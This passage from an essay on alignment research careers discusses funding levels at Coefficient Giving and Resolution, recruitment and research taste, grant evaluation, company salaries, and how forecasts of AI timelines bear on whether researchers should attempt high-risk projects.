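A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, replied to the complaint about money in the same thread. The grantmaker counted about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical work aimed at high-assurance safety, done by people who know the alignment literature well. The grantmaker said this didn't settle whether funders discourage ambition, and that Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more.

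It has since done so. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million in commitments to AI safety and related fields in 2025 and an expected total of more than $1 billion in 2026. One of the new grants, $160 million, or four times the total in the thread, went to Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment theory and related experiments. Geoffrey Irving leads Resolution, and Daniel Murfet co-founded it. Money for high-risk projects is therefore less scarce than when Braun wrote, at least for people this funder already trusts.

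### Would physicists do better?

John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, thinks the field has recruited the wrong people. In his 2024 post-mortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, he assumes that most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of ones that matter for survival, and tries to explain why.

He imagines two new graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, produces some small results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding.

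Suppose 50 newcomers start like Alice, on a hard problem, and 50 start like Bob, on an easier one. If 20% of the first group and 80% of the second stay in the field, 10 ambitious researchers and 40 less ambitious ones remain. Ambitious people would then make up half of the newcomers but only a fifth of the experienced researchers, even though nobody had become more cautious with age. The studies of scientific careers had the same selection problem.

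Job security would keep more researchers like Alice in the field, but Wentworth wouldn't see much gain in that, since his Alice was right that she was making no progress. He also describes a third newcomer, Carol, who reaches the central difficulty, sees no way to approach it, and turns back almost by reflex to an easier problem. She finds a justification afterwards, and if someone talks her out of it, she finds another.

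He proposes recruiting people who can see where to start. He thinks they need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a "physics postdoc", although he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He blames the field's reliance on university clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, because they mostly attract typical science undergraduates. He has tried training people instead and believes nothing replaces years of technical study. He would also like the recruits to form a community largely separate from the current field.

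A physics postdoc counts as early-career here because the post is temporary, but has perhaps eight years of training and is new to alignment. Wentworth's answer therefore concerns technical depth, which neither "senior" nor "early-career" describes well. It is also mostly opinion. He offers no figures, admits that he is speculating about what other researchers are thinking, and apologises for being unfair to them. One commenter in Braun's thread doubted that research taste in other fields is much evidence of taste in alignment, and the pivot penalty is another reason for caution.

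In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt says he spent about ten years on those problems and doesn't especially recommend them. He considers them so hard that stopping the development of more powerful AI matters more. He writes that the most important problems tend to be the least legible, meaning that others can't easily see what the work is or whether it is any good. People who choose them should expect less funding, fewer positions, less mentorship and fewer collaborators.

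tsvibt advises them to do some legible work alongside, to keep lines of retreat open, and to feel free to decide that the price is too high. That is better, he thinks, than taking a loosely related job and pretending that it addresses the hard part. He offers all this without evidence and says so. But it amounts to an insurance argument from someone who has paid the premium himself, and it applies with most force to those who have nothing to retreat to.

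### When nothing tells you whether the theory is right

Nobody has an AI much more capable than today's on which to test a theory of how to align one, whereas a chemist with a wrong theory usually finds out when the reaction fails. This is part of the appeal of Bob's small results. Funders and fellowships somewhat share his preference, since a paper is at least evidence of work. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* criticises the pressure on fellows to produce output, but concedes that a fellowship with that pressure is probably better than one that produces 30 deeply confused people and no papers.

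Weak feedback makes it harder to justify having beginners learn the craft first. In the earlier example, practising first was the better choice for a beginner with more than 11 years left. If weak feedback means that five years of practice raise her chance of success from 5% to only 7%, instead of 10%, she needs more than 18.5 years left for practising first to be the better choice. Commenters in Braun's thread suspected a similar problem at MATS, which put a lot of effort into teaching research taste up to 2024. One called the results mixed. Another thought the effort had failed because nobody could measure whether anyone's taste had improved.

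It is also harder in alignment to tell who already has good taste. A professor who has spent 20 years proving theorems has had thousands of corrections from referees, colleagues and failed proofs, far more than someone who has spent 20 years on a theory nobody can test. If the skill transfers, experience in a field with good feedback may therefore be worth more than experience in alignment itself, which supports Wentworth's view.

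Researchers can generate some of their own feedback. tsvibt recommends the Builder/Breaker game, in which a researcher proposes a complete design for a safe and useful AI, looks for the fundamental reason it can't work, and then does the same to other people's designs. He thinks newcomers should do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, and should start with complete designs, because someone who works on one component can always assume that the difficult part is in another. The game takes few resources and doesn't require a secure job, and an Alice who plays it might learn within weeks what would otherwise take her months.

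However, it can only reject ideas. Resolution hopes to do better by combining mathematics with experiments, because a false idea would then have to pass two kinds of check. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but add that their theorems will describe simplified versions of real training, so even a formal proof will leave something to test by experiment. This gives an advantage to people who can do both or who work with someone who can, which seldom includes beginners working alone.

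### Few people can judge an ambitious proposal

Few people may be qualified to decide which of these projects to fund. One commenter in Braun's thread thought, with 80% confidence, that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate the typical ambitious proposal. Those people also have strong opinions and their own research to do. Braun said leading interpretability researchers could handle many more requests for funding advice than they receive, so some of the shortage may come from too few people asking them.

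Suppose 100 unknown researchers send in proposals, ten of which deserve funding. A specialist recognises 80% of the good ones and wrongly accepts 10% of the rest, so she approves 8 good proposals and 9 bad ones. A generalist recognises 60% and wrongly accepts 40%, so he approves 6 good ones and 36 bad ones. Nearly half of the specialist's grants go to good projects, compared with one in seven of the generalist's, which is only slightly better than the one in ten expected from picking at random. A sensible generalist would therefore look for other evidence, most obviously the applicant's record.

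That pushes money towards senior researchers, whatever the funder thinks about age. Coefficient Giving now moves very quickly when the recipient has an established reputation. It says it approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, 12 days after their first conversation, to help him set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that its grant took six weeks. Irving had been chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. A funder can check a reputation like his in a day, but would need much longer to check an untested theory by someone who has published nothing.

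Judgements of newcomers are also unreliable. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* points out that most assessments of skill rest on proxies, and mentions people who gave up on the field after two training programmes rejected them. A professor has other evidence of her ability, so she is less likely to give up when a funder rejects her proposal.

Funders can offset some of this by helping applicants develop their ideas. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), Jake Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, writes that the researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to pay for one experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague $1 million for a much more ambitious project, and they went on to found a company that develops methods for proving software correct. They told Mendel that they probably would not have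 aimed so high without the grant.

But this takes time from people who are hard to find. Mendel's team had three grant investigators and expected to give out more than $140 million in 2025, about $47 million each. He wanted to hire people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them don't want to leave research. Even with its larger 2026 budget, Coefficient Giving names staff time as its main constraint. One critic, commenting on Mendel's post, thought most of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers didn't understand the hard parts of alignment well enough to recognize good work on them. The critic had sent the funder a list of about ten people who did, many of whom would rather distribute some of its money part-time than give up research.

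Similar arrangements exist elsewhere. The grant to Resolution includes a small budget for supporting other people's research. *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a platform where independent evaluators rank projects, donors choose which rankings to follow, and each evaluator receives 2% of the money that their ranking directs. Experts can be paid for their judgement this way without a permanent job, but their fee depends on whether donors follow their rankings, not on whether the projects succeed. An evaluator who favours an unknown young researcher with a strange theory therefore risks earning less.

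### Company pay

People who could do high-risk projects can often earn much more elsewhere. Braun guesses that Steven Byrnes, who has funding for his work on the brain, could earn more than ten times as much by joining an AI company and doing less ambitious safety research. If that means $800,000 a year instead of $80,000, a five-year project costs the researcher $3.6 million in lost pay, even if it succeeds. That is much more than the six months of salary that a sponsor might promise after a failure.

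Resolution's founders say that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few bets, most of them purely empirical. They think a researcher who joins a company with a promise of freedom would find it hard to resist its urgent short-term problems. Neel Nanda's view of interpretability has shifted in a similar way, from seeing a low chance of an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance of a medium one, according to the summary of his interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Nanda has given scientific reasons for the change, and he may well be right. But a company that expects results would reward the second view more than the first, so it is hard to know how many researchers reached it on the evidence alone.

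Company pay most tempts people with a few years of machine-learning experience, because they have the skills companies want but not yet the savings to turn the salary down. A new graduate without an offer gives up less pay by pursuing a theory, and a mathematician with tenure may prefer the university anyway. Someone who has spent ten years at a company can live on savings.

Companies' demand for engineers could also benefit researchers by protecting them against failure without any help from a funder. Someone whose theory failed after two years of training and testing models could probably get an engineering job, but someone who spent those years on the mathematics of ideal agents might not. This protection may therefore cover high-risk experimental projects but not theoretical ones, which are usually harder to fund in the first place.

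Funders are beginning to close the gap. Coefficient Giving now encourages the organisations it supports to offer higher salaries. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, though without matching the shares company staff receive. Of its $160 million, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs, and apparently not on research results. Its founders also plan to raise more if they can show success. This combination of early protection and later reward is close to Manso's contract for exploration, but it covers a whole group of researchers instead of one. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research, on the grounds that some ideas are better pursued outside the leading companies.

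### How many years are left?

All of this assumes that there will be time to use the results, and forecasts of how much time remains differ by decades. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave estimates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an "automated coder", an AI that could take over the coding work of an AI company. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for general AI, if it arrives before 2100. The institute sets a high bar for general AI, which must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

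The two groups are therefore forecasting different events, and their different definitions explain some of the gap between their forecasts. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress. Someone choosing a project still has to plan for some date.

In the extreme case, a person's alignment research is useful until the forecast date and worthless afterwards. A one-year test with a 10% chance of raising her output fivefold then increases her expected total output only if she has more than 3.5 useful years left. The table applies this threshold, and the longer ones for tests that take more time or are less likely to succeed, to a 30-year-old with 40 working years ahead and a 60-year-old with ten, both starting in October 2026.

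| Forecast date | Useful years left, at 30 and at 60 | Tests worth running at 30 | Tests worth running at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 1.75 and 1.75 | none | none |
| Mid-2030 | 3.75 and 3.75 | one year at 10%, barely | one year at 10%, barely |
| 2050 | 23 and 10 | one year at 10% or 2%, five years at 10% | one year at 10% |

Under the 2050 forecast, the younger researcher has the advantage described in the horizon argument. Under either of the earlier dates she has no advantage, because both researchers have the same amount of time left. With 3.75 years left, each can expect 3.85 units of work from testing and 3.75 from ordinary research, so the choice hardly matters. With 1.75 years left, each can expect 1.05 units from testing and 1.75 from ordinary research, so both should stay with ordinary research.

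Few people are certain of a date, however, and uncertainty favours the test. If the only possibilities are mid-2028 and 2050, the 30-year-old loses 0.7 units by testing in the first case and gains 7.8 in the second, so she should test unless she is more than 92% sure of the early date. The 60-year-old gains only 2.6 units in the second case, so he should test unless he is more than 79% sure. Hardly anyone is that confident. A post from Redwood Research (2026) describes a large move towards earlier dates, but still puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 slightly below 30%.

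This result changes if a year of alignment work is worth more when time is short, perhaps because fewer people will have done the necessary research by then. Suppose such a year counts ten times as much. The 30-year-old should then test unless she is more than 53% sure of the early date, while the threshold for the 60-year-old is 27%. If both put the chance of the early date between 27% and 53%, only the younger researcher should take the risk.

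These figures count only the researcher's own use of the result. If 50 colleagues could use it too, a one-year test with a 2% chance of success would break even within three months of ending, so it would be worthwhile even if the deadline were mid-2028. If the colleagues needed a year to learn the method, the benefit would come too late for a mid-2028 deadline but well before a mid-2030 one. A five-year test would end in late 2031, too late for either deadline however good its odds. Early forecasts are therefore a much stronger reason to avoid slow projects than to avoid ones that are unlikely to succeed. The best person for a project with a low chance of success is whoever can run the test quickly and get others to use the result, usually someone with colleagues, equipment and a reputation.

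AI agents also complicate the deadline, since an automated coder would speed up both alignment research and the AI development it needs to keep up with. If agents took over enough incremental work to halve the value of a person's ordinary year, while a breakthrough kept its value, the threshold for the one-year test would fall from 3.5 years to about 2.1. People would then have more reason to attempt high-risk projects, if they could still judge the results.

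Resolution's founders want to influence how companies train their most capable models within two or three years. They don't know of any single approach that is highly likely to work, so they are running several at once, "all of which could fail", in one organisation, where a partial success in one approach might fill a gap in another. If the teams worked separately and exchanged ideas every six months, they would have only four to six exchanges in that time. Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, two of the three newcomers who started Timaeus in 2023, are on the founding team.

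The next newcomers will find it harder to join. Resolution plans to grow to between 40 and 80 staff in two years, but doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. That is reasonable on a two-year plan, because a student who needs three years of training would be ready too late. But if the 2050 forecast is more accurate, the same policy across the field would leave it short of experienced researchers through the 2030s. The founders acknowledge that they may reduce opportunities for newcomers, and they have asked for ideas on how the field could create postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own research programmes.
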